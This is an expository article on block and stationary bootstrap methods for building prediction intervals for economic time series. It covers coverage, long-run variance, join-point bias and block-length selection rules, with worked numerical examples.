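# Block and stationary bootstrap prediction intervals for economic time series

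## What is a prediction interval, and why do dependent data make it hard to build?

A prediction interval is a range, computed from past data, that should contain a future value with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might predict that the economy will grow by 2% next year, with a 90% probability that growth will be between −0.5% and 4.5%. Standard formulas for such ranges assume that forecast errors follow a known distribution, usually the normal one. Bootstrap methods avoid that assumption by drawing at random from the observed data to build thousands of artificial series, whose spread of outcomes determines the interval. The original bootstrap draws observations one at a time, which suits independent data, but economic data are not independent, since one weak quarter tends to follow another. Block bootstraps therefore draw runs of consecutive observations. In one version,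 the stationary bootstrap, the length of each run is also random.

Much long-range planning relies on ranges of this kind. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) note in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* that the US Congressional Budget Office projects federal spending and revenue for the coming decades every year, and that pension funds and insurers plan over similar periods. They write that the Office's January 2000 outlook allowed for an average recession within ten years, but the 2008 recession was more severe. Central banks and statistical institutes that publish a coverage level with a forecast are also checked afterwards on whether that level held, as Oancea (2026) notes in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*.

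### The error of a single future value

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed, unknown parameter, such as the mean growth rate of an economy. A prediction interval has to be wider because the future value is itself random, as Wolf and Wunderli (2015) explain in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*. Suppose a series has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecaster has 320 independent observations. A 90% confidence interval for the mean extends about 0.09 either side of the estimate, while a 90% prediction interval for the next observation extends about 1.65. More data will shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but leave the prediction interval almost unchanged.

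The usual argument for assuming a normal distribution also does not apply to forecast errors. By the central limit theorem, the average of many observations is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the individual observations, which is why textbook confidence intervals work in large samples. But the forecast error for one date is not an average of many things. Wolf and Wunderli illustrate this with a first-order autoregression, a model in which each value equals a constant, plus a fixed fraction of the previous value, plus a new shock. As the sample grows, the errors in estimating the constant and the fraction vanish, and the forecast error becomes next period's shock with its sign reversed. If the shocks are skewed, the forecast error stays skewed at any sample size.

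Suppose the shocks have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but are skewed, with many small gains and occasional steep falls (one minus a standard exponential variable behaves like this). A 99% interval based on the normal distribution extends 2.58 either side of the forecast. The outcome then falls outside it 2.8% of the time instead of 1%, always on the downside, and more data does not fix this. For confidence intervals, the bootstrap refines a method that already works in large samples, but Wolf and Wunderli argue that for prediction intervals it provides large-sample validity in general settings where the normal formula does not.

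### Coverage and width

Nominal coverage is the probability the forecaster aims for, such as 90%. Empirical coverage is the share of trials in which the interval contained the future value. In a simulation, each trial is an artificial series. Chudý and colleagues generated 10,000 series for each of their designs, built an interval from the first 260 values of each, and counted how often it contained the average of the values that followed. With real data there is only one history, so the trials are successive dates within it, and the forecaster uses only the data before each date. This is called a pseudo-out-of-sample test.

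A wide enough interval contains every outcome, so intervals should also be judged by their width. Chudý and colleagues divide the median width of their intervals by the width of the range that holds the central 90% of the actual outcomes. A ratio of 1 is right, and 0.5 means an interval half as wide as it should be. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026), a study of 90% intervals for inflation figures, also counts severe misses. In that study, intervals that allowed for dependence covered six more of 134 outcomes than intervals that assumed independence. Most of that gain came from greater width. Stretching the independence intervals to the same width, around their own midpoints, gave nearly the same results.

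A prediction interval can also have 90% coverage on average but coverage far from 90% given the observed data. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) defines conditional coverage as the probability that the interval contains the future value, given the observed data. This probability varies with the data, and its expected value over all the histories the series might have produced is the unconditional coverage.

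The rest of this section uses the example x_t = 0.7x_{t−1} + e_t, where x_t is the deviation of a series from its mean in quarter t and e_t is an independent normal shock with variance 1. Across all histories, x_t has variance 1.96, so the range from −2.30 to 2.30 contains next quarter's value 90% of the time. If the latest quarter was exactly average, that range has a 98% chance of containing next quarter's value. If the latest quarter was two standard deviations above average, the chance is only 63%. An interval centred on 0.7 times the latest value and extending 1.645 either side has a 90% chance of containing next quarter's value in both cases, and it is 29% narrower.

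An interval that ignores current conditions tends to miss several times in a row. Misses can cluster even with much better forecasting models. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) evaluated models with drifting coefficients and found that empirical coverage was quite close to the nominal 68% for all variables and horizons, but that the misses for interest rates often clustered in time.

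Estimation error also makes an interval's coverage depend on the sample used to build it. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (Zhang and Politis, 2020) considers a linear regression with normal errors of known variance, where the textbook interval has exactly its nominal coverage on average over samples. Conditional on the sample, however, coverage reaches the nominal level in only about 68% of samples. In the rest, it falls short because the estimated centre of the interval is more than about one standard error from the truth.

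### Two targets

Forecasters use prediction intervals for two targets. One is the value h quarters ahead, such as inflation in the final quarter of next year. The other is the long-run average over the next m quarters, such as mean growth over the coming decade.

Uncertainty about a single future value grows with the horizon and then levels off. In the example, the variance of the forecast error is 1 at one quarter, 1.85 at four quarters and 1.96 in the limit. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) applies this general principle by not letting intervals narrow as the horizon grows. The interval for an average of future values does narrow, because good and bad quarters offset each other. The 90% interval for the mean of the next 40 quarters extends 0.84 on either side, compared with 2.30 for a single distant quarter.

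Current conditions also affect the average of many future quarters much less than they affect the next quarter. If the latest quarter is two standard deviations above the mean, the expected value of the next quarter rises by 1.96, which is more than the half-width of the correct one-quarter interval, but the expected average of the next 40 quarters rises by only 0.16. Chudý and colleagues rely on this when they treat the distribution of a long average as nearly the same with or without knowledge of the recent past. Block bootstraps assemble artificial series from runs taken anywhere in the sample, with no link to the latest observation, so they are better suited to long-run averages than to the next quarter. *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* (2019) rules them out as a way to generate one-step-ahead predictions.

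Intervals that each cover a single date with 90% probability usually cover the whole path with a lower probability. If a forecaster publishes a 90% interval for each of the next twelve months and the misses are independent, all twelve outcomes fall inside their intervals with a probability of 0.9^12, or 28%. Misses are rarely independent in practice, and Wolf and Wunderli note that the probability then depends on how the misses are related.

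### Stationarity, long-run variance and long memory

Resampling the past to describe the future makes sense only if the two are alike. The formal condition is stationarity, which means that the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values does not depend on when the run begins. Values in a stationary series can still depend strongly on the values just before them. The autocovariance at lag k, written γ(k), is the covariance between values k periods apart, and dividing it by the variance γ(0) gives the autocorrelation. In the example, the autocorrelation is 0.7 at one quarter, 0.24 at one year and 0.06 at two years.

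The variance of an average depends on all the autocovariances through the long-run variance, γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + …. *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis* (Politis, 2003) identifies this sum as the limit of the variance of √n times the mean of n observations, so an average over m quarters has a variance close to the long-run variance divided by m. In the example, the long-run variance is 1.96 × (1 + 2 × 0.7/0.3) = 11.11. This is more than five times the variance of a single observation, because quarters above the mean tend to cluster and are offset by quarters below it far less than if the quarters were independent.

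A series has long memory when its dependence dies out so slowly that its autocovariances add up to infinity, for instance when they shrink in proportion to 1/√k at lag k. Such a series has no finite long-run variance to estimate, and averaging helps less than usual. Making the span four times as long halves the standard deviation of an average under short memory, but only reduces it to about 71% of its original value when the autocovariances shrink like 1/√k. Coverage also becomes erratic. In simulated series with very strong memory, *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) found that even with about a million observations per series, the realized coverage of nominal 90% intervals varied from 84% to 94% across series, excluding the most extreme 5% of cases.

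### What macroeconomic data add to the problem

US quarterly GDP figures begin in 1947, which makes about 319 quarters by autumn 2026. If growth had the autocorrelation in the example, 319 quarters would give an estimate of its mean about as precise as one from 56 independent observations. They contain fewer than eight non-overlapping decades, which is very little data for building an interval for average growth over ten years. Chudý and colleagues point out that the simulations behind one well-known method for long-run averages used 6,000 observations and a horizon of 168, whereas economists typically have a few hundred observations and a similar horizon.

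Many economic series are also persistent. Their volatility changes over time, so an interval whose width reflects average past volatility can be too narrow or too wide. Structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a series' mean, variance or dynamics, violate stationarity, and Chudý and colleagues regard structural change as inevitable over horizons of decades.

### Why resampling single observations fails

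*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap for independent observations from one distribution. The analyst draws n values at random with replacement from the n observations, computes the statistic of interest, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the sampling spread of the statistic. The analogous method for a long-run average is to draw m values, average them, repeat, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages as the ends of a 90% interval. Even with independent data, a resample never contains a value larger than the largest one observed, which the survey *Forecasting* (2020) cites as the reason the method fails for extremes.

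When dependent data are resampled with independent draws, every autocovariance except γ(0) disappears from the resampled series. The resampled mean still has a normal distribution in the limit, but with the variance of one observation instead of the long-run variance. A longer sample does not help, because the error remains in the limit. Kesar Singh pointed out this problem in 1981, and Lahiri (2003) proves the result for series whose dependence ends after a fixed number of periods, in a textbook chapter called *Bootstrap Methods*.

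For the series with coefficient 0.7, resampling single observations gives 1.96 in place of 11.11. The interval for a long-run average is then √(1.96/11.11) = 0.42 times the right width. A correct 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side, this one reaches 0.69, and a normal variable falls within 0.69 standard deviations of its mean only 51% of the time. The calculation takes the mean of the series as known and the horizon as long. At shorter horizons the loss is smaller but still large, with coverage of 68% for the average of four quarters and 53% for the average of 40. The same arithmetic applies to other series:

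| Series (shocks of variance 1) | Variance of one observation | Long-run variance | Width relative to the right width | Coverage at nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Each value is a shock plus half the next shock | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 78% |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.7 | 1.96 | 11.11 | 0.42 | 51% |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.9 | 5.26 | 100 | 0.23 | 29% |
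| Autoregression, coefficient −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 1.73 | 99.6% |

The second row is Lahiri's example, in which dependence lasting only one period lowers coverage by twelve percentage points. In the last row, high and low values alternate, and the interval is much too wide. Economists get such series when they difference data more times than necessary.

*tsbootstrap* (2026), which describes a software package for resampling time series, contains a test on 5,000 simulated series of 200 observations with coefficient 0.9. The test used confidence intervals for the process mean rather than prediction intervals, but the error in the variance is the same. At a nominal 90%, intervals from resampling single observations covered the true mean 27.8% of the time, close to the 29% calculated in the table. Resampling in blocks, which keeps the observations within each block in their original order and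 so preserves their dependence, raised coverage to roughly 70%. Künsch proposed this remedy in 1989 and Liu and Singh in 1992, in response to Singh's finding, as Peligrad (1998) recounts in *On the Blockwise Bootstrap for Empirical Processes for Stationary Sequences*.

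## How do block bootstraps resample a time series?

All block bootstraps join runs of consecutive observations end to end, but they differ in where a run can start, how long it lasts and whether it can continue past the end of the sample.

Statisticians cut time series into blocks long before the bootstrap existed. Politis traces the practice to Bartlett (1946) and Quenouille (1949), and then to Carlstein (1986), who estimated the variance of a statistic by computing it on many short stretches of the data. Künsch (1989) turned this into a bootstrap in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations* by drawing blocks of a fixed length at random, with replacement, and tried it on sunspot numbers. According to Kreiss and Lahiri's *Bootstrap Methods for Time Series* (2012), Liu and Singh independently devised the same scheme and named it the "moving block bootstrap". Politis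 and Romano added the circular block bootstrap in 1992 and the stationary bootstrap in 1994.

### One algorithm

Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, give a single algorithm that covers the circular and stationary schemes. It starts from N observations and a chosen number b:

1. Wrap the data around a circle, so that the first observation follows the last.
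2. Draw starting points at random, with each of the N positions equally likely.
3. Draw a length for each block from a distribution that depends on b.
4. From each starting point, copy as many consecutive values as the block's length, and join the blocks in the order of the draws.
5. Keep the first N values.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 thousands of times gives thousands of artificial series. A forecaster who cares about the next m quarters can keep m values in step 5 instead of N.

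If every block has length b, the algorithm is the circular block bootstrap. The moving block bootstrap also uses blocks of length b but doesn't wrap the sample into a circle, so each block must fit inside the sample and start at one of positions 1 to N − b + 1. The stationary bootstrap keeps the circle and draws each block's length from a geometric distribution, so a block has length k with probability (1/b)(1 − 1/b)^(k−1). The mean length is b, but lengths vary widely. With b = 4, a quarter of the blocks contain a single observation and 32% contain more than four. When b = 1, all three schemes reduce to Efron's resampling of single observations.

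If the analyst has several series, such as growth and inflation, each observation is a vector, and a block copies all the series over the same dates. This preserves the relationship between growth and inflation within each quarter. For seasonal data, Politis recommends a block length that is a multiple of the seasonal period, with starting points one such period apart. In quarterly data, every block might start in a first quarter and last four, eight or twelve quarters, so that first quarters always follow fourth quarters in the artificial series. The random block lengths of the stationary bootstrap break this alignment, so that method needs seasonally adjusted data.

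### Twelve quarters by hand

The first row of figures in the table below gives a country's growth, in percent, over twelve quarters. Growth averages 0.4%, and output falls in quarters 6 and 7. Let b = 4, and suppose the random starting points are quarters 6, 11 and 8. In the circular scheme, three blocks of four fill the series. In the stationary scheme, suppose the random lengths are 2, 5 and 6. The last block supplies only five of its six values, because they complete the twelve quarters.

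| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: growth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Circular: source quarter | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Circular: growth | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Stationary: source quarter | 6 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
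| Stationary: growth | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The circular series averages 0.36% and the stationary series averages 0.47%. The moving block bootstrap could not have produced either series, because a block of four quarters cannot start at quarter 11 unless the data wrap around to the first quarter.

Both artificial series contain larger changes than any in the data, where growth never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points in one quarter or rose by more than 0.6. The circular series drops from 1.0% to 0.0% between positions 8 and 9, and the stationary series rises from −0.6% to 0.6% between positions 2 and 3.

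### Why geometric lengths give a stationary series

Politis and Romano (1994), in *The stationary bootstrap*, argued that if the data are stationary, the artificial series should also be stationary, conditional on the data. Earlier block schemes lacked this property, but geometric block lengths provide it. A tutorial by the statistical software company SAS gives an equivalent description of the method that makes the reason easier to see. The analyst picks the first quarter at random, then builds the series one value at a time. With probability 1/b, the next value comes from a new random quarter. Otherwise, it comes from the quarter that follows the current one on the circle.

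The proof has three steps:

1. Every position is equally likely to hold any of the N quarters. This is true of the first position by construction. If it is true of one position, it is true of the next, because a random jump lands on every quarter with equal probability, and a single step around the circle just moves equal probabilities along by one place.
2. The probability of going from one given quarter to another is the same at every position. The chance of a jump is always 1/b, however long the current block has lasted.
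3. The probability of any particular run of quarters is therefore 1/N times a product of these step probabilities, and the position where the run begins does not enter into it, so the artificial series is stationary.

This proof uses no property of the data, so the artificial series are stationary even if the original series has a structural break. In that case, they switch between the old and new conditions at random dates.

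Step 2 fails when block lengths are fixed. In the circular scheme with b = 4, new blocks start only at positions 5 and 9. Positions 1 and 2 therefore hold neighbouring quarters, whose covariance in the example is 0.19, while positions 4 and 5 hold independent draws, whose covariance is zero. The standard deviation of an average also depends on which positions it covers. Over repeated resampling of the twelve quarters, it is 0.39 for the average of positions 1 to 4 but 0.33 for the average of positions 3 to 6, which straddles two blocks. In the stationary bootstrap, it is 0.35 for any four consecutive positions. In the moving scheme, step 1 fails too, because the first position of a block can hold only quarters 1 to 9.

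It is debatable how much the stationarity of the artificial series matters. In *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays*, Gonçalves and White (2001) proved that the moving and stationary schemes both estimate the variance of a sample mean consistently under the same conditions. Their result allows for data that are not stationary, as long as the mean does not vary too much over the sample. They conclude that the method does not need the artificial series to be stationary. Stationarity does mean, however, that a forecaster need not worry about where the block boundaries fall within the forecast period.

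### What the joins lose

Dependence is weaker in the artificial series than in the data, because values on either side of a join are unrelated. For the stationary bootstrap, the loss has an exact formula. Take two positions k quarters apart. With probability (1 − 1/b)^k, no jump occurs between them, and their values come from quarters that are k apart on the circle. If a jump does occur, the later value is independent of the earlier one and adds nothing to the covariance. Given the data, the autocovariance of the artificial series at lag k is therefore

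(1 − 1/b)^k × c(k),

where c(k) is the circular sample autocovariance. To compute c(k), the analyst multiplies each quarter's deviation from the sample mean by the deviation k quarters later on the circle, and averages the N products. It equals the ordinary sample autocovariance at lag k plus the one at lag N − k, as Nordman (2009) notes in *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance*. The lag N − k term comes from pairs that straddle the point where the end of the sample meets the beginning. In the twelve-quarter example, the circular autocorrelation is 0.78 at lag 1 and 0.33 at lag 2. With b = 4, these fall to 0.58 and 0.18 in the artificial series.

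With fixed blocks of length b, the covariance of two values depends on their positions. Averaged over positions, a share 1 − k/b of the pairs k quarters apart lie in the same block, and none do once k reaches b. The next table applies both formulas to the autoregression with coefficient 0.7 and shocks of variance 1, using its true autocovariances instead of sample estimates.

| | True series | Fixed blocks, b = 10 | Geometric blocks, b = 10 |
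|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Autocorrelation at lag 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Autocorrelation at lag 5 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Autocorrelation at lag 10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Long-run variance | 11.1 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

Both schemes lose about a quarter of the long-run variance, although most of the autocorrelations fall only slightly. *Theoretical Comparisons of Block Bootstrap Methods* (Lahiri, 1999) showed that the common schemes have the same bias to a first approximation. Longer blocks lose less of the variance but leave fewer distinct stretches of the series to draw from.

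Andrews (2004), in *The Block–Block Bootstrap*, calls this the join-point problem. It also affects statistics that depend on neighbouring values. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, plotted each value of a 512-observation series against the one before it, and did the same for an artificial series made of 64 blocks of eight. The artificial series had points in two corners of the plot that were empty in the original. To estimate a lag-1 correlation, he suggests resampling pairs of consecutive values instead of single values, so that every pair in the calculation occurred in the original series. This works for statistics that involve a few neighbouring values, but it does not repair the artificial series, which a forecaster needs.

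Another remedy is to choose blocks that fit together. *Matched-block bootstrap for dependent data* (Carlstein, Do and colleagues, 1998) proposes favouring blocks that, in the original data, follow values similar to those at the end of the current block. In the circular series above, the second block ends with growth of 1.0%. Matching would favour a next block that starts at quarter 4, which followed growth of 0.9%, over one that starts at quarter 8, which followed −0.6%. Carlstein and colleagues found that matching reduces the bias in the estimated variance of the mean and barely changes how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The gain is largest for series whose future depends on the past only through the latest value. But they had no satisfactory theory for the full distribution, and a prediction interval depends on the distribution's tails.

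Tapering pulls the values near the ends of each block towards a common value, such as the sample mean, before the blocks are joined. Kreiss and Lahiri report that for both matching and tapering, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/b² rather than 1/b.

### The ends of the sample

In the moving scheme, observations near the ends of the sample appear too rarely. Quarter 1 belongs to only one block, quarter 2 to two, and so on up to quarter b, and the counts fall in the same way at the end of the sample. With twelve quarters and b = 4, there are nine possible blocks with 36 places in total. Quarters 4 to 9 fill four places each and quarters 1 and 12 only one each, whereas equal treatment would give every quarter three. In the general formula from Gonçalves and White, observation t has weight t/(b(N − b + 1)) when t is below b, and 1/(N − b + 1) in the middle of the sample.

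In the example, growth was strong at both ends of the sample and weak in the middle, so the moving scheme gives too much weight to the recession. Its artificial series average 0.27% over repeated resampling, against 0.4% in the data. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to b/N, so it is much smaller in long samples, but quarters near the ends still get less weight. With 319 quarters and blocks of 20, the latest quarter appears in one of the 300 possible blocks, whereas a quarter in the middle of the sample appears in 20. If the economy has been changing, this is a drawback for forecasting because the quarters most like the present appear least often.

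An analyst who uses moving blocks to estimate sampling error should therefore measure deviations from the mean of the resampling distribution (0.27% here), not from the sample mean. Kreiss and Lahiri warn that using the sample mean makes the approximation less accurate. The circular and stationary schemes avoid this problem because they give every quarter the same weight, which makes the two means equal.

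A drawback of the circle is that it makes the last observation the neighbour of the first. If the series is stationary, this join is no worse than any other. In the example, it puts growth of 0.8% next to growth of 0.8%. If the series has a trend, the join creates a large artificial jump. Suppose output grows by 0.5% a quarter for 319 quarters. The last value is then 4.9 times the first, so a block that crosses from the end of the sample to the beginning contains a fall of 80% in a single quarter. With blocks of 20, or an expected length of 20, this happens about once per artificial series on average.

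Leaving the end of the series unjoined to its start does not help much, because the joins between blocks can also put a recent level next to one from decades earlier, and the artificial series still have no trend. Paparoditis and Politis (2002), in *Local block bootstrap*, state that the block bootstrap does not apply directly to nonstationary series. Economists therefore usually resample growth rates instead of levels, or remove the trend first. One benchmark method in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) removes the trend by subtracting a smoothed mean from each observation, then draws circular blocks from what remains.

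A series has a unit root when it wanders without returning to a fixed mean but its changes are stationary. *Unit Root Testing via the Continuous-Path Block Bootstrap* proposes a modified block bootstrap whose artificial series also have a unit root and keep the dependence between successive changes.

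## How long should the blocks be?

Longer blocks lose less of the long-run variance but make the estimate of it noisier. With 200 quarters and blocks of 40, only five blocks fit side by side, so the estimate depends heavily on what happened in those five. Formulas exist for both the loss and the noise, and the best block length balances them.

### Bias and noise

With fixed or geometric blocks, the joins remove a share of about k/b of the autocovariance at lag k, as long as k is small compared with b. Adding up these losses over all positive and negative lags gives a bias in the long-run variance of about −G/b, where

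G = sum over all lags k of |k| × γ(k).

G gives more weight to distant lags, so it is large when dependence lasts a long time. It is zero for independent data, where short blocks do no harm. The formula requires G to be finite, so it does not apply to series with long memory.

The noise in the estimate of the long-run variance, g(0), is easiest to work out for blocks that do not overlap. A sample of N observations contains N/b blocks of length b. Each block's average has a variance of about g(0)/b, so b times the sample variance of the block averages estimates g(0). The sample variance of n independent normal values has a variance of about 2/n times the square of the true variance. If the block averages are roughly independent and normal, setting n = N/b gives the estimate a variance of about 2g(0)² × b/N.

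The variance of the other schemes is also about D × b/N, but the constant D differs. Nordman derives it by writing each scheme's estimate as a weighted sum of sample autocovariances, whose variance is about 4g(0)²/N times the sum of the squared weights. In the circular and moving schemes, the weights fall linearly from 1 to 0 over b lags, and their squares add up to about b/3, so D = (4/3)g(0)². The geometric weights of the stationary bootstrap continue past lag b, and their squares add up to about b/2, so D = 2g(0)², the same as for non-overlapping blocks.

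### The best length for estimating the variance of a mean

The mean squared error of the estimate is its squared bias plus its variance:

G²/b² + D × b/N.

The first term falls as b grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives −2G²/b³ + D/N = 0, so the best length is

b = (2G²/D)^(1/3) × N^(1/3).

Substituting the two values of D gives a best block length equal to the cube root of 1.5 × N × (G/g(0))² for circular blocks and the cube root of N × (G/g(0))² for stationary ones. For a given sample size, the best length in each case depends only on the ratio G/g(0). Eight times as much data doubles the best length.

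For an autoregression with coefficient φ, the ratio G/g(0) equals 2φ/(1 − φ²). With φ = 0.7, the ratio is 2.75 and its square is 7.54. For 200 quarters, the best block length for the circular bootstrap is the cube root of 1.5 × 200 × 7.54, or 13.1 quarters. The best expected length for the stationary bootstrap is the cube root of 200 × 7.54, or 11.5 quarters. The table below applies the formulas to this series, whose true long-run variance is 11.1. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

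| Block length b | Bias, both schemes | Standard deviation, circular | Typical error, circular | Standard deviation, stationary | Typical error, stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6.1 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | −3.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 13 | −2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | −1.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 40 | −0.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Even at the best block length, the circular scheme's typical error is 36% of the true value. With a coefficient of 0.9, the best length rises to 30 quarters, so fewer than seven blocks fit side by side, and the typical error is about 55%.

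Small departures from the best block length make little difference. With larger ones, blocks that are too short do more harm than blocks that are too long. For both schemes, halving the best length raises the mean squared error by 67%, while doubling the length raises the error by 42%. Politis and Romano found the stationary bootstrap less sensitive to a poor choice of length, but the formulas, which are first approximations, do not show this advantage.

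### How much accuracy do random lengths cost?

The value of D for the stationary bootstrap was wrong in the literature for about a decade. In 1999, Lahiri concluded that stationary bootstrap estimates had at least three times the variance of estimates from moving or circular blocks of the same length. In his formula, the variance of the other schemes depended only on g(0), but the variance of the stationary bootstrap also depended on short cycles in the data. The formula implied that, for some series, the stationary bootstrap's efficiency relative to the others could be arbitrarily close to zero.

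Politis and White disputed that last claim in 2004. Using the same variance formula, they calculated that the lowest achievable mean squared error of the circular scheme was between 33% and 48% of the stationary bootstrap's. The gap was smaller in their simulations, with ratios from 0.71 to 0.94 for positively dependent series. They attributed the discrepancy between the calculations and the simulations to using estimated block lengths instead of the ideal ones.

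Nordman traced the problem to a sign error in Lahiri's proof. With the sign corrected, the terms from short cycles cancel and D falls to 2g(0)². He checked this on simulated autoregressions with coefficients of 0, 0.3 and −0.5. As the samples grew, the variance of the stationary bootstrap's estimate approached that of non-overlapping blocks.

*Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009) revised the ratio to (2/3)^(2/3), or about 0.76. Since the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3), the stationary bootstrap needs 50% more data to match the circular scheme. This is a moderate disadvantage, given that the stationary bootstrap produces artificial series that are themselves stationary.

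### An automatic rule

In practice, the forecaster does not know G or g(0). Politis and White estimate both from the correlogram, which is a plot of the sample autocorrelations against the lag. Their rule has five steps:

1. Draw a band of ±2√(log₁₀N/N) around zero on the correlogram. For 200 observations, this is ±0.21.
2. Find the smallest lag L after which the next five autocorrelations all lie inside the band.
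3. Give every autocovariance up to lag L full weight, then let the weights fall in a straight line to zero at lag 2L.
4. Add up the weighted autocovariances to estimate g(0), and add up the same terms multiplied by |k| to estimate G.
5. Put the two estimates into the formula for the best length.

The weights in step 3 form a "flat-top" window, which gives the short-lag autocovariances full weight. A window that began to fall at lag 1, as the block weights do, would shrink these autocovariances, and the chosen block length would then reflect the same bias that the blocks introduce.

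Applying the rule to the true autocorrelations of the 0.7 series shows why it tends to choose blocks that are too short. The autocorrelation is 0.24 at lag 4 and 0.17 at lag 5, so with N = 200 the rule sets L = 4 and the window ends at lag 8. This gives an estimate of 9.7 instead of 11.1 for g(0), and 18.8 instead of 30.5 for G. The error in G is larger because G depends more on the distant lags that the window removes. The resulting lengths are 10.4 quarters for circular blocks and 9.1 for stationary ones, about a fifth below the best values.

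Sampling error can make the correlogram hard to read. In Politis and White's example of 500 simulated observations from an autoregression with coefficient 0.3, the rule gives L = 6. It would give L = 12 if it required six autocorrelations inside the band instead of five, and L = 1 if the band were slightly wider. Politis and White would choose L = 1 because flat-top windows work best when short, and they advise forecasters to look at the correlogram every time. In their original simulation, one series of 200 nearly independent values received a block length of 64.

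Software now limits such accidents. Stashevsky's *Select an Optimal Block-Length to Bootstrap Dependent Data (Block Bootstrap)* documents an R package that caps the block length at the smaller of 3√N and N/3, which is 43 for 200 observations. By default, the package uses a band of 1.96 instead of 2, so its results can differ from those of other programs when an autocorrelation is close to the edge of the band. The Python library arch also implements the corrected rule and reports a length for each bootstrap scheme. None of these safeguards helps if the series has a structural break, which can keep the autocorrelations outside the band at long lags.

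### The rule in simulations

Patton and colleagues reran the simulations with the corrected constant. They generated 1,000 series for each design, applied the rule to each one, and used the chosen length to estimate the long-run variance.

| Coefficient | N | Best length, stationary | Best length, circular | True long-run variance | Mean estimate, stationary | Mean estimate, circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
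| 0.7 | 200 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 11.11 | 7.69 | 8.21 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 18.2 | 20.8 | 11.11 | 9.12 | 9.46 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| −0.4 | 200 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| −0.4 | 800 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

For the series with coefficient 0.7 and 200 observations, the mean estimate was 7.7 with stationary blocks and 8.2 with circular blocks, against a true value of 11.1. With 800 observations, the means rose only to 9.1 and 9.5. When the coefficient is negative, G is also negative and the estimates are too high.

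The rule worked fairly well. For the 0.7 series with 200 observations, the chosen lengths averaged 86% of the best length for the stationary bootstrap and 90% for the circular scheme. Most of the shortfall in the variance would remain even at the best lengths, because the formula allows some bias to reduce noise. At those lengths, this bias, −G/b, is −2.7 for stationary blocks and −2.3 for circular ones.

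Measuring deviations from the sample mean lowers the estimate further, because the sample mean lies closer to the data than the true mean does. Each estimated autocovariance falls by about g(0)/N, and the weighted sum multiplies this loss by roughly b for circular blocks and 2b for stationary ones. In this example, that lowers the estimate by about 0.7 for circular blocks and 1.1 for stationary ones. Because the loss grows with block length, very long blocks also produce estimates that are too low.

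In one type of interval that Chudý and colleagues study for a long-run average, the half-width is proportional to the square root of the estimated long-run variance. An estimate of 7.7 instead of 11.1 makes the interval 17% too narrow, which lowers its coverage.

### Other targets need other lengths

The rule minimizes the mean squared error of an estimated variance, which penalizes an estimate that is too low by 4 as much as one that is too high by 4. For a forecaster who wants 90% coverage, the low estimate is worse. In the 0.7 example, it reduces the coverage of an interval for a distant long-run average by nearly nine percentage points, while the high estimate raises coverage by less than five. This is a reason to use longer blocks than the rule gives, although how much longer is unclear.

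*On Blocking Rules for the Bootstrap with Dependent Data* (Hall, Horowitz and Jing, 1995) showed that the best block length depends on what the bootstrap estimates. For a sample of size N, it grows in proportion to N^(1/3) for a bias or a variance, N^(1/4) for a one-sided distribution function, and N^(1/5) for a two-sided one. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) defines a one-sided distribution function as the probability that a statistic t is below some value x, and a two-sided one as the probability that |t| is below x. If the sample grows from 200 to 800 observations, the best length rises by 59% for a variance, 41% for a one-sided probability and 32% for a two-sided one.

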